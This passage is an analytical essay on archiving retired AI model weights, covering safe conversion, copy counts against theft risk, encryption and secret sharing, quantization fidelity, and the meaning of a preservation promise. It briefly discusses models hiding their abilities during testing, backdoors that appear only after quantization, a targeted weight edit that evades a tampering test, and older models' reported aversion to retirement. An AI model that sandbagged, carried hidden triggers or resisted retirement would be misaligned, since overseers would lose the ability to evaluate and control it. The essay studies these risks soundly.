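2. **Open in isolation.** They copy the files to a machine with no network connection, no passwords or signing keys, and no access to the archive. They scan the files, then load them in restricted mode with the newest version that works. If restricted mode refuses a file, they find out which function it needs and why before allowing it.
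3. **Convert.** They write the tensors to safetensors files and take nothing else off the machine. A malicious pickle could have tampered with the output, so a strict safetensors reader on a second machine checks each file's header and size.
4. **Compare every tensor.** For each tensor, they compare the name, shape, number format and every bit. The isolated machine shouldn't do this, since malicious code there could fake the result. A recent PyTorch checkpoint is a ZIP archive that keeps the pickle instructions apart from the raw numbers, so a separate program can read the numbers without running the pickle.
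5. **Record both hashes.** A signed record lists the hashes of the original and converted files, the version of the converter, and the result of the comparison. Staff then erase the isolated machine.

In step 4, the program must compare bits, not numerical values. A numerical comparison treats 0 and −0 as equal although their bits differ, and it treats the special value "not a number" as unequal even to itself. If the two versions are on separate hard drives, reading both at once takes no longer than a routine full check.

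The comparison can't show that the weights themselves are harmless. A backdoor will survive conversion, and malware can too. Düzgün cites a 2021 study in which researchers hid a program in the lowest bits of a model's weights. Such a program does nothing unless other software extracts and runs it.

### A format for fifty years

A programmer in 2076 may have to write a new loader from only the file and its documentation. The format should therefore contain no instructions for the loader to execute and be simple enough to implement in about a day. Its specification should allow only one reading of any valid file and account for every byte. The file should begin with a recognisable file signature and a version number, so the programmer knows which specification to look for.

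Safetensors meets most of these requirements. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended adding a signature and a version number, and replacing JSON with a stricter format, but the file still begins with the length of a JSON header. A version number will matter more as the format grows, because Hugging Face plans to formalise support for more compact number formats, including some with fewer than eight bits per weight.

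A custodian can fill these gaps without inventing a format. It can reject repeated names when it archives the file, and store the specification as plain text with the source code of a short loader and a tiny example file with its values written out, like the one above. The chat template is a program, so it needs separate treatment. If the custodian saves sample conversations with the exact text the template produced from them, the programmer can write a replacement and test it without running the old template.

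## Do more copies make the archive safer?

Repairing a damaged shard requires an intact copy, so archivists want many copies, in different places and under different managers. Engineers who protect AI models from theft want few copies, because a thief needs to reach only one. The cost of storage hardly matters. Rosenthal (2014), in *Talk at FAST BoF*, calculated that at 2012 prices a single payment of about $1,000 per terabyte would keep three copies on disk forever if storage kept getting 30 to 40% cheaper each year. If prices fell by only 10% a year, the payment would double, to $4,000 for the 2 TB example.

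### How LOCKSS keeps copies in agreement

Archivists have tested the value of keeping many copies most thoroughly with LOCKSS ("Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"). Rosenthal and others at Stanford built it so that libraries could preserve the electronic journals they subscribe to. Each library runs a cheap computer, called a peer, that holds its own copy of the journals. No central system controls the peers, so an attacker has no single point to target.

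The peers check one another by voting. Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003), in *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS*, describe the protocol, in which each peer calls a poll on its copy about every three months:

1. The peer picks 20 others at random from a list of those it has dealt with recently and invites them to vote.
2. Each voter hashes its own copy afresh. In the version that *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* describes, it includes a new random number from the peer that called the poll, so it can't send a hash it saved years ago.
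3. The peer compares the votes with its own copy. If all 20 vote and at least 17 agree with it, the copy is sound. If three or fewer agree, the peer fetches a replacement from a voter who disagreed and counts again. Anything in between sets off an alarm, and librarians have to investigate.

An attacker who wants to replace a good copy without setting off the alarm needs to control all but three of the voters. If a third of all peers are corrupt and all 20 invited peers vote, the chance of this is about 3 in a million. But a poll needs only ten votes to be valid, and with ten votes the chance rises to about 2%. The attacker can improve these odds by behaving well for years and recommending other corrupt peers, until they make up most of the good peer's list.

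Several rules slow this down. Every vote requires a large amount of deliberately wasteful computation, so keeping up thousands of fake identities takes a lot of computing power. Each peer calls polls on its own schedule, which an attacker can't speed up. After each poll, the peer adds a few names from a list of institutions that its librarians know personally.

Maniatis and colleagues simulated an attacker with unlimited computing power who took over some of 1,000 peers, stayed hidden for up to 20 years and then attacked for up to ten. They counted the damage as irrecoverable once more than half of the copies were corrupt or under the attacker's control. With the strongest settings, an attacker who began with 34% of the peers never caused irrecoverable damage. A reader's chance of receiving a bad copy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points above what the initial takeover had caused. Attackers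 who began with 35 to 40% of the peers succeeded in at most 12% of runs.

Rosenthal (2014) reports in *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* that about 150 libraries were using LOCKSS by 2014, and that a typical item had copies at a couple of dozen of them. There were that many copies because each library keeps its own copy of what it has paid for, not because anyone calculated how many copies safety requires. Rosenthal explains that LOCKSS was designed to use more disk in order to save on legal fees, since an hour of a good copyright lawyer's time cost as much as 12 TB of disk.

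LOCKSS also needs many copies because journal publishers did not sign their files or supply a manifest, so agreement among many libraries was the best available evidence of what the original contained. A model developer that has put its manifest's hash on public record can check each copy against the manifest instead. If six of seven copies of shard 217 have changed and the seventh matches its hash in the manifest, the seventh is right. The other copies are needed only for repairs, and a few are enough for that.

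Some of the LOCKSS rules would still help an archive with only three copies. The LOCKSS designers reasoned that a preservation system exists to prevent change and never needs to change anything quickly. A custodian could therefore delay every deletion or overwrite by a month, which would give staff time to notice a stolen account or a faulty script. The custodian could also require a person to investigate whenever copies differ, instead of having them repaired automatically.

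### Why security engineers want few copies

Theft of a model's weights is more serious than theft of a journal article, which costs the publisher a little money. The thief gets all of the model's capabilities without the developer's safeguards, and nobody can take the weights back. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of protection against theft. Level 1 covers basic precautions, and level 5 (SL5) could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

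From level 2 upwards, RAND recommended bringing all copies of the weights together on a limited number of monitored systems. At level 3, the copies belong in "a small number of centrally managed locations". There may be separate copies for training, research and public service, but researchers can't make their own. At level 5, any copy that isn't serving users sits on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND argued that strong defences around one copy are useless if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

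RAND left the integrity and availability of weights outside its scope, so its advice does not weigh the danger of losing a model. Later work on weight security still favors central control. Another RAND report, on protecting the ideas behind AI models, contrasts those ideas with weights, which "can be centralized and secured". Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the highest security level.

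*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from March 2026, is the most detailed successor and includes integrity and availability among its goals. The standard would keep a developer's most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each sit in a single building. A developer may have several enclaves at different sites, so the standard allows spare copies, but no network may connect the enclaves directly. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Operations on the weights need two people's approval.

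These restrictions still allow regular integrity checks. If the hardware limited outgoing data to 100 kilobytes per second, sending the 2 TB model would take about 231 days and sending a single 5 GB shard about 14 hours, but a 32-byte hash would leave almost instantly. Enclaves on different continents could therefore report their hashes every month, and a courier could bring a replacement shard on the rare occasions when one was needed.

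Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft as individuals, so their work does not commit either company to it. No developer seems to have published a policy on the number or location of its copies. A company has some reason to keep the locations secret, because a list would help a thief, but it could still publish the number of copies and whether one administrator can delete them all.

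### Loss against theft

Adding copies lowers the risk of losing every copy but raises the risk that at least one is stolen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that over thirty years each copy has a 10% chance (p) of becoming unrecoverable and a 2% chance (q) of being stolen. If the copies fail independently and nobody repairs them, the chance of losing all n copies is pⁿ. The chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

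The third column of the table adds a 1% chance that a single event destroys every copy. The chance of losing everything is then 0.01 + 0.99 × pⁿ.

| Copies | All lost, if failures are independent | All lost, with a 1% shared cause | At least one stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 1.0% | 13.2% |

If the copies fail independently, going from three to seven makes losing all of them 10,000 times less likely. When the shared cause is included, the four extra copies lower the risk of total loss only from 1.1% to 1.0%, while the risk of theft more than doubles.

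Shared causes of loss are common. One account may have permission to delete every copy, or all the copies may depend on one company's survival. Rosenthal adds that separate problems tend to occur together, since operators make more mistakes while coping with an attack, and insider abuse makes an organisation more likely to run out of money. He considers these connections extremely hard to model, so nobody can say whether 1% is a reasonable figure for a particular company. Still, once there are three copies, removing a shared cause almost always protects the archive more than adding a fourth copy.

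Repairs also help more than extra copies do. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* distinguishes faults that are visible immediately from latent faults, which can't be repaired until someone finds them. If a copy has a 10% chance of failing over thirty years, its chance of failing in any one year is about 0.35%. If staff keep two copies, check both every year and replace any bad one, they lose the model only if both copies fail in the same year. The chance of that happening over thirty years is about 0.04%, which is lower than the chance of losing three copies that nobody checks. Checking also doesn't create another copy that a thief could steal.

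Making the copies more independent, however, can also make theft easier. If one set of passwords opens all the sites, a thief who has it can take any copy, while a thief without it may get none. Extra copies under the same management therefore add less to the risk of theft than the table indicates, but they also protect less against loss. Giving a copy to a different organisation, with its own staff and software, makes it less likely that one event will destroy every copy, but it also gives thieves another set of people and systems to attack. The archivists and the security engineers disagree more about this independence than about the number of copies.

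### Copies that are no use to a thief

Several arrangements try to spread the risk of loss without spreading readable weights.

A developer can encrypt each shard with a secret key, give the encrypted files to outside custodians, and list the hashes of both the original and encrypted versions in its manifest. The custodians can then hash the encrypted files every year without being able to read them. Anyone who steals the files can't use them without also getting the key or breaking the cipher.

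However, all the copies now depend on one key. If it is lost, every copy becomes unreadable at once, but the yearly hash checks will still pass. Maniatis and colleagues used no long-term secrets in LOCKSS because they considered them effectively impossible to replicate, audit or repair, and likely to leak over time. RAND's level 5 makes the problem worse because it forbids any alternative way of recovering a key. A custodian that encrypts its archive should at least decrypt one shard every year and compare its hash with that of the unencrypted original.

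The developer can use secret sharing to reduce its dependence on a single key, splitting the key into n shares, any k of which can rebuild it. Suppose the secret is the number 5, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The developer picks a random number, 4, and adds it to the secret once for the first holder, twice for the second and three times for the third, which gives 9, 13 and 17. Dividing these by 11 leaves remainders of 9, 2 and 6, which are the shares. The first two holders can recover the secret by doubling the first share and subtracting the second, which gives 16, and then taking the remainder after division by 11, which is 5. The first holder alone learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret would produce a 9 with some choice of random number.

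Splitting the weights into shares this way would be wasteful, because each share is as large as the original, so five shares of the 2 TB model would take up 10 TB. Encrypting the model and splitting only the 32-byte key is simpler. If there are five holders and any three can rebuild the key, it can still be recovered after two go out of business, and a thief would have to steal three shares to get it.

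The key is most vulnerable when the holders combine their shares, because the whole key then exists on one machine. A tamper-resistant device could reduce this risk. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a "secure weight module" that would store the weights and run the model inside sealed hardware. It would resist theft better than today's protected processors. But hardware designed to keep everyone out also makes the weights hard to recover when it breaks, so an archive would still need an encrypted copy elsewhere.

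Erasure codes, which rebuild missing blocks within a file, also work across sites. The developer divides the model into four pieces of 0.5 TB, computes two check pieces of the same size, and stores each of the six at a different site. Any four can rebuild the model, so the archive survives the loss of any two sites. Three full copies would give the same protection but take up 6 TB instead of 3 TB.

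For a single model, that saving is worth very little. Coding also leaves the weights exposed, since four of the sites each hold a quarter of them in readable form. A quarter of the weights won't work as a model, but it could reveal a good deal about how the developer built it. Encrypting the model before dividing it solves this, but adds a key to look after.

**Keeping one full copy and storing its hash in many places** exposes the weights least. Any number of outsiders can hold the hash, and the developer can periodically prove to them that it still has the file without making another copy. But nobody can rebuild a model from its hash, so if a fire destroys the only copy, the weights are lost.

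With the same invented risks as before, and no shared cause, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Nobody can recover the model | A thief gets the whole model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three readable copies | 0.1% | 5.9% | Every site is a target |
| Three encrypted copies, with the key shared among five other holders, any three of whom can rebuild it | 1.0% | 0.0005% | Three lost shares destroy every copy |
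| Six coded pieces, of which any four are enough | 1.6% | 0.0002% | Four sites hold readable quarters |
| One readable copy, with hashes elsewhere | 10% | 2.0% | No means of repair |

Encryption with a shared key is about as safe against loss as two readable copies, and nearly immune to theft. Letting any two of the five holders rebuild the key would lower the chance of losing the key from 0.9% to 0.05%, but would make it easier to steal. These figures assume that the holders are independent of one another and that the developer keeps no readable copy. A developer that wants to study the old model from time to time will probably keep one, which adds that copy's 2% risk of theft.

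### Models that perhaps nobody should keep

In *On model weight preservation*, Häggström argues that some models should have no stored copies. He imagines someone discovering that a model Anthropic has offered to the public for some time is extremely good at designing biological weapons, breaking into computers or improving itself. Anthropic would need to shut it down at once. If the danger were severe enough, keeping the weights might be unacceptably reckless, so the company would have to break its promise to preserve them. Häggström thinks this situation is plausible enough that Anthropic should not have made the promise.

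His argument depends on how well developers can test a model before releasing it, and he thinks they do it badly. A capable model might hide its abilities during testing, and people have often found new abilities in models months after release. He also rejects one of Anthropic's reasons for preservation, that it may discourage models from misbehaving when they face replacement. He thinks a developer should never deploy a model it has to placate.

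The objection is strong against a promise without exceptions but weaker against Anthropic's later wording, which allows exceptions in extreme cases. The objection also leaves open whether deletion is better than very secure storage. A reader who replied to Häggström suggested keeping a dangerous model offline in a maximum-security facility, where researchers could study how it came to behave as it did, and permanently deleting it on a set date. That would preserve the evidence until then, but the weights could still be stolen in the meantime.

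An exception that allows deletion is only useful if the developer can still delete the weights. Once it has given readable copies to seven organisations, all seven have to destroy theirs, and none can prove that it hasn't kept another, because there is no equivalent of a proof of retrievability for showing that someone doesn't have a file. Deletion is impossible once the weights are published, and RAND accordingly saw no value in securing particular copies of a published model.

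Encrypted copies are easier to recall because holders can destroy enough shares of the key to make the files unreadable and leave the files where they are. If any three of five holders can rebuild the key, destroying three shares leaves two, which is too few. In general, if any k of n holders can rebuild the key, n − k + 1 of them must destroy their shares, so a rule that tolerates more lost shares also makes deletion harder. The recall may not last, because someone may have saved an encrypted copy in the hope that the cipher will one day be broken.

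A cautious developer could therefore wait before sending even encrypted copies outside the company. After a year or two of public use, people will have discovered more of what the model can do, and the developer will know better whether it might ever need to delete the model. Until then, it could keep two or three copies at its own separate sites and record only the hash elsewhere.

### Choosing a number

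The right number of copies depends most on how bad theft would be compared with total loss. With the shared cause included, a second copy cuts the risk of total loss by 8.9 percentage points and raises the risk of theft by 2.0, so it is worth having unless theft would be more than about 4.5 times as bad as loss. A third copy is worth having only if loss would be at least 2.2 times as bad as theft, and going from three copies to seven only if loss would be at least 74 times as bad.

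Those ratios could lead to different answers for different models, and for the same model at different times. While a model is still among the most capable, theft would probably do far more harm than loss, so its developer should keep few or no readable copies outside its most secure sites. Ten years later, anyone may be able to download a better model. A thief would then gain little from the old one, but historians and former users would still regret losing it, so the developer could keep more copies.

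The probabilities are mostly unknown. Measured failure rates for disks and tapes cover only part of p, which also includes the risk of bankruptcy, mistaken deletion and lost keys. There is even less evidence for q. RAND knew of at least one leading model that had permanently leaked, and possibly a second, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many copies developers held, for how long, and how many thefts went unnoticed or unreported. Developers could report such incidents to a common body without revealing where they keep their copies.

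A custodian can look for shared causes of failure without waiting for anyone else's data, by listing every person, account, key, supplier and building whose failure would affect all the copies at once. If a new copy would not remove anything from that list, it is probably not worth the extra risk of theft.

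## Does a quantized, converted or repaired copy keep a promise to preserve a model?

Suppose a developer revives the 2 TB model in 2056 from files that do not match the reference hash from 2026. The staff explain that someone converted the checkpoint to a newer format, compressed it to save space, or rebuilt a shard after a disk failed. Whether the developer has kept its promise depends on what it means to preserve the weights, and people could reasonably mean any of these:

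- **The same bytes.** Every file is bit-identical to the original.
- **The same values.** Every weight is the same number, although the file may store it differently.
- **The same behaviour.** The revived model answers as the retired one did, apart from the normal differences between machines.
- **The same individual.** If the retired model involved someone with interests of their own, that individual still exists or can resume.

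A copy with identical bytes is guaranteed to have identical weight values, and it will behave the same way if the software that runs it is right. Whether the model was ever an individual, and whether that individual would survive in such a copy, are philosophical questions.

### Six kinds of copy

| Copy | Same bytes | Same values | Same behaviour | Same individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lossless change of format | No | Yes | Yes, if the software loads it correctly | As likely as with an exact copy |
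| Rounding to somewhat fewer bits | No | No | Probably close | Disputed |
| 4-bit quantization | No | No | Often similar on average, different in detail | Disputed |
| Exact repair with an error-correcting code | Yes | Yes | Yes | As likely as with an exact copy |
| Repair by retraining a lost part | No | Only in the undamaged part | At best on the prompts tested | Disputed |
| Distilled successor | No | No | An imitation | No, on most views |

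Converting bfloat16 weights to a 32-bit format only adds 16 zero bits to each weight. The 2 TB model grows to 4 TB and its hash changes, but a program can remove the zeros. If the custodian also kept the original file headers, the rebuilt files will match the 2026 hash, which proves that the conversion lost nothing. A conversion can lose information even if the number of bits stays the same. For example, a bfloat16 weight of 0.00000001 becomes zero in float16.

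An error-correcting code recomputes lost data exactly, so the repaired shard matches its old hash. Retraining does not guarantee an exact repair. Suppose every copy of shard 217 is lost. It held 2.5 billion weights, or 0.25% of the model. Staff could replace the missing weights with random numbers and train only those until the model reproduced the outputs recorded in 2026. But a record of 1,000 prompts, with 20 probabilities at each of 500 positions, contains only 10 million numbers. That is far too few to determine 2.5 billion weights, so many different versions of the shard could match the record equally well.

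A distilled successor is a new, usually smaller model that developers train to imitate the old model's answers. It may answer like the original on familiar subjects, but it contains none of the original's weights.

### What 4-bit quantization changes

A quantizer divides the weights into small blocks and sets a scale for each block. It then stores each weight as a small whole number, which the software later multiplies by the scale. At four bits per weight, this shrinks the 2 TB model to a little over 0.5 TB. With a scale of 0.1, for example, the weights 0.70, 0.32, −0.11 and 0.04 become 7, 3, −1 and 0, and the model runs with 0.7, 0.3, −0.1 and 0. Nobody can recover the exact original weights from the stored numbers, because every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 in that block becomes a 3.

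Average test scores can hide the effects of quantization. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and quantization makes it get 40 of those wrong and 40 others right, it will still score 700, but anyone who relied on one of the lost answers would notice. More sensitive tests detect a difference, and Karvonen and colleagues' 2025 test did so within 300 tokens, but detecting a difference doesn't show that users would notice or mind it.

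Some quantized copies are faulty. Liu and Tsai cite a 2026 study that tested 327 quantized files from public model collections and found unreported defects in official releases. Liu and Tsai also measured how errors in the scales of a 4-bit model with 1.5 billion weights affected its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. Making every main scale 0.5% too large raised perplexity by 0.29%, an error of 1% raised it by 0.98%, and an error of 2% made the model useless.

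Researchers have shown that an attacker can also hide behaviour in a full-precision model so that it appears only after quantization. Such attacks may be hard to reproduce, since Liu and Tsai tried published code for one on a small model and did not get a working backdoor. Still, staff who test an archived original and then serve a quantized copy should test the copy too.

### Can anyone recreate a quantized copy?

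If a developer served a quantized model but archived only the original, it would have to quantize the original again to recover what users talked to. Liu and Tsai's October 2026 study examined how often outsiders could do this for models in the GGUF format. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and dropped two that had no weight file. For each of the other 198, they checked whether the publisher had disclosed four things:

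1. the full-precision weights
2. the version of the quantizing program
3. the calibration data, if any, which tells the program which weights to round most carefully
4. the environment in which someone built the program, such as the compiler and type of processor

Outsiders could get the weights and calibration data for 148 of the 198 repositories. But none of the 198 recorded enough about the version and environment, partly because GGUF has no standard field for them. Nineteen of the accompanying descriptions named the llama.cpp release used for quantizing, but none named the compiler or processor.

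Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four unusually well-documented repositories of Qwen models, an 8-bit and a 4-bit version of each. The published information was enough for only one. The descriptions left out two settings:

- **The recipe for each tensor.** The label on a 4-bit file suggests a standard mix of number formats, but the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision. The finished file lists the format of each tensor, so Liu and Tsai could copy the recipe from there.
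- **Floating-point contraction.** This compiler setting decides whether a processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds the product to 5.61 first, the answer is 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.0088. Such differences can change the scale that the quantizer picks for a block.

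With both settings right, seven of the eight files matched on x86 processors, the usual kind in servers, and five matched on ARM processors. Two of the failures on ARM had the same values but different bytes, because they stored blocks of zeros differently. The 4-bit version of the largest model, which has 7 billion weights, failed on both kinds of processor. An older release of llama.cpp had produced that file, and that release adapts to the processor it is compiled on. The best attempt matched 170 of the file's 339 tensors.

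The calibration data was harder to recreate. Liu and Tsai recomputed it for one model using the same text and release, but none of its 186 entries exactly matched the published version. The entries typically differed by only about 0.005%, yet quantizing with the new data changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

These cases were favourable because the models were small and the publisher disclosed more than most. A developer with its own quantizing software might do better if it kept complete records. Archiving the quantized files it served would be simpler, and for the 2 TB example would take about another 0.5 TB.

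### Why a signature on the original does not cover the copy

The developer's signature covers the original file's hash. The quantized file has a different hash, and comparing the two hashes can't show that one file came from the other. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but this only identifies the maker. To show that the copy is faithful, someone has to repeat the quantization and get the same file.

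Liu and Tsai therefore propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a list of everything used to make the quantized copy, including the original's hash, the recipe, the calibration data and the build environment. Independent parties could then repeat the quantization and post their results in a transparency log.

A tester who can't reproduce the file exactly could measure whether it differs by more than untampered builds differ from each other. In one model with 1.5 billion weights, changing the contraction setting altered 0.22% of the weights in the 4-bit file, typically by 0.014 standard deviations of the tensor's weights. Moving a 4-bit weight to the next allowed value changes it by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly twenty times as much. A test that counts large changes could therefore detect random tampering once it affected between 0.02% and 0.2% of the weights, depending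 on how many build environments the tester had to allow for.

This test missed a targeted edit. A language model has a row of weights for each token, which helps determine how likely the model is to produce that token next. Liu and Tsai made small changes to a single row, each below the size that the test counts as large, and the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The edit worked because all the changes shifted that token's score in the same direction. A thousand contributions of 0.001 add up to 1 if they all have the same sign, but to only about 0.03 if their signs are random. The method succeeded on two of three prompts, so passing the test doesn't show that a copy is trustworthy.

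### Proofs that a copy stays within limits

Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, propose a way to prove to outsiders that a modified model differs from its base only within agreed limits, without revealing the weights of either. They had fine-tuning in mind, where a cloud company might promise a small update and secretly make a large one. Their proofs cover three kinds of limit:

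- **The size of the change.** A public formula assigns a random plus or minus sign to each weight. The developer adds up all the changes with those signs and proves that the total is below a threshold. With many different sets of signs, a large change would almost certainly produce at least one total that is too big.
- **The rank of the change.** Many fine-tuning methods add the product of two thin tables of numbers to a tensor. For a tensor of 16,384 by 16,384 weights, a change of rank 4 takes only 131,072 numbers to describe, compared with 268 million for an arbitrary change.
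- **The number of weights changed.** The developer proves that all but a fixed number of weights are the same as before.

For each model, the outsider holds only a commitment, which works like a salted hash. Shang and Chen also prove that some limit on the allowed changes is unavoidable, because a proof that allowed arbitrary changes would have to grow in proportion to the number of weights.

The proof for the size of the change has a flaw. It limits the spectral norm, which measures how much the change can stretch an input, but the random totals depend on the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Adding 0.001 to each of the 16,384 weights on a tensor's diagonal gives a spectral norm of 0.001 but a Frobenius norm of 0.128. An honest developer who stayed within the limit would almost certainly fail the test. Limiting the Frobenius norm instead would fix this.

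The only limit that would suit a quantized copy in an archive is one on the total size of the change, because rounding changes nearly every weight a little. Such a limit can't rule out a targeted edit. If 4-bit rounding moves each weight in that large tensor by about 0.08 standard deviations, and an attacker then moves every weight in one row by 0.10 standard deviations, the total size of the change grows by only about 0.005%. Shang and Chen acknowledge that their proofs certify the weights, not the model's behaviour, and that small changes can have disproportionate effects.

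The developer also can only make the proof while it has both sets of weights, and keeping the original would then be better than proving that the copy is close.

### What would have to survive?

The blog Meditations on Digital Minds expresses doubt that preserving weights would help anyone survive, even if the copy is perfect, because weights may be to a model what DNA is to a person. Suppose a company promises to keep a person's DNA and, after the person dies, to create people with the same genes who will live happily. The person should not expect to survive as one of them, or accept their happiness as compensation for past harm.

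One objection is that DNA does not contain a person's character, whereas weights hold most of a model's psychology. The blog's reply is that a person would not survive death merely because a double in a distant galaxy had the same genes and psychology. This is a good argument that resemblance is not enough, but an archived copy, unlike the double, comes from the original.

The blog defines a continuant as anything that an individual causes to share most of its psychology. Copying weights from one machine to another would create one. On this view, a 4-bit copy could also count as a continuant, since the original caused it and it keeps most of the original's character. The case for a distilled successor is weaker because it may share only the style of the original's answers. One reservation in the blog is that a model in service runs on many machines, each with its own line of copies, so keeping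 one file might do nothing for the other lines.

If the individuals are the machines that run the model, a developer would have to keep all of those machines. The blog gives estimates from three language models that storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost less than $100 a year, and that keeping all the hardware would cost between a million and a hundred million times as much. These are only guesses, but no company is likely to keep all those machines.

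The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether it has a real mind. If he is right, a bit-identical checkpoint without any saved conversations preserves none of these entities, while continuing a saved conversation on a 4-bit copy might preserve one. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, considers the search for the entity's physical location reasonable but thinks it reaches a dead end.

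*Model Weight Preservation is not enough* asks developers to commit to preserving instances as well as weights, in case the instances matter morally. Saving conversations would be much cheaper than saving machines, but *Meditations on Digital Minds* expects saving conversations to achieve little, because most of a model's psychology is in the weights. Saved conversations also contain users' private information.

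In *On Deprecations*, Tessera and Janus (2025), founders of the research lab Anima Labs, object to retirement itself. They treat the weights as central to a model's identity, but argue that an archive saves only the model's material basis and not its place in the world. While a model is in storage, its users move on and its conversations and communities dissolve. If it were revived after many years, it would be a "weights-identical-but-newly-arrived entity". They also argue that if nobody ever revives a model, its retirement is permanent in practice.

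The usual defence of retiring models is cost. Tessera and Janus reply that developers could retire a model only when demand falls, or transfer it to a foundation. Mowshowitz supports continued access to major models but warns that reliable service can be surprisingly expensive. A developer can keep its promise by storing the weights intact and never running them, and Tessera and Janus object that this is too little to promise.

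Others think that nobody owes a model anything. Mowshowitz quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who describes current models as "a stateless bag of floating point numbers" and can't take seriously the idea that they have morally relevant preferences about retirement. Willison still fully supports archiving weights, and on his view the promise could matter to users and researchers. A stricter sceptic could say that a company announcing its own policy has not promised anything to anyone in particular. Even then, the company would mislead the public if it kept a 4-bit copy and let people believe it had kept the original.

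### How to read the promise

People can interpret a promise by its words, by what its audience understood, or by its purpose. The word "weights" most naturally refers to the numbers, so a lossless conversion keeps the promise and a distilled successor does not. A 4-bit file is harder to judge by the words alone, because it contains weights, but not the ones training produced.

People expect different things from Anthropic's promise. Researchers who want to study a model's internal calculations would expect the original weight values. Users care about the model that answered them, which may have been a quantized copy. A developer that kept only the full-precision original could therefore satisfy the researchers but be unable to give users exactly what they had before.

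The promise may also be addressed to models, and Anthropic has published some of what two of them said in interviews before they retired. Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardize the interviews and give more support to users who valued a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and a support page. Claude Opus 3 said that it was "at peace" with its retirement and hoped that its "spark" would "endure in some form" to guide future models, as Anthropic reported in 2026. Even a distilled successor might satisfy that hope if it is taken literally. In these accounts, Anthropic does not mention asking either model whether a converted or quantized copy would be acceptable.

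These answers are weak evidence of what the models wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that the interview's context and the model's trust in the company can bias the answers. In the discussion Mowshowitz collected, Janus argued that Sonnet 3.6 tends to become neutral when a subject is uncomfortable, and another commentator suggested using outside interviewers. Mowshowitz replied that conversations with outsiders also take place in a particular context and do not necessarily reveal a truer self. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, an essay for Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) reports that older Claude models were much more averse to retirement than newer ones, and suspects that the newer ones have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company.

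Meditations on Digital Minds also reports conversations about exact preservation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, in which both said they would rather have their weights modified than preserved unchanged. The paper suggests that a modified model might be more capable, or closer to values it would endorse on reflection. A developer could respect such a preference by modifying a copy and leaving the original unchanged.

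Anthropic said that the purpose of its promise was to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". Philosophers disagree about what matters for a model's survival, but keeping the exact files leaves the most options open, because a developer can make a 4-bit copy from the original at any time but can't recover the original from that copy. If an accident destroys the original and only a quantized copy survives, the developer should keep that copy and admit that it has fulfilled only part of the promise.

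A developer could remove most of the ambiguity by promising the following:

> For each model we release, we will keep at least one bit-identical copy of the full checkpoint, with its tokenizer, configuration, chat template and the software needed to run it. If we served a quantized version, we will keep those exact files too. We will publish the hash of each manifest on the day we archive the model. We may make converted, quantized or modified copies, but they will not replace the originals. If we lose part of an original and cannot restore it to match its hash, we will say so publicly and call any retrained version a reconstruction. A new model trained to imitate the old one does not fulfil this promise. If we ever have to delete a model, we will announce which one and why. This is a promise to keep files and the means to run them. It does not guarantee public access, and it applies whether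 or not a model is the kind of thing that can survive.
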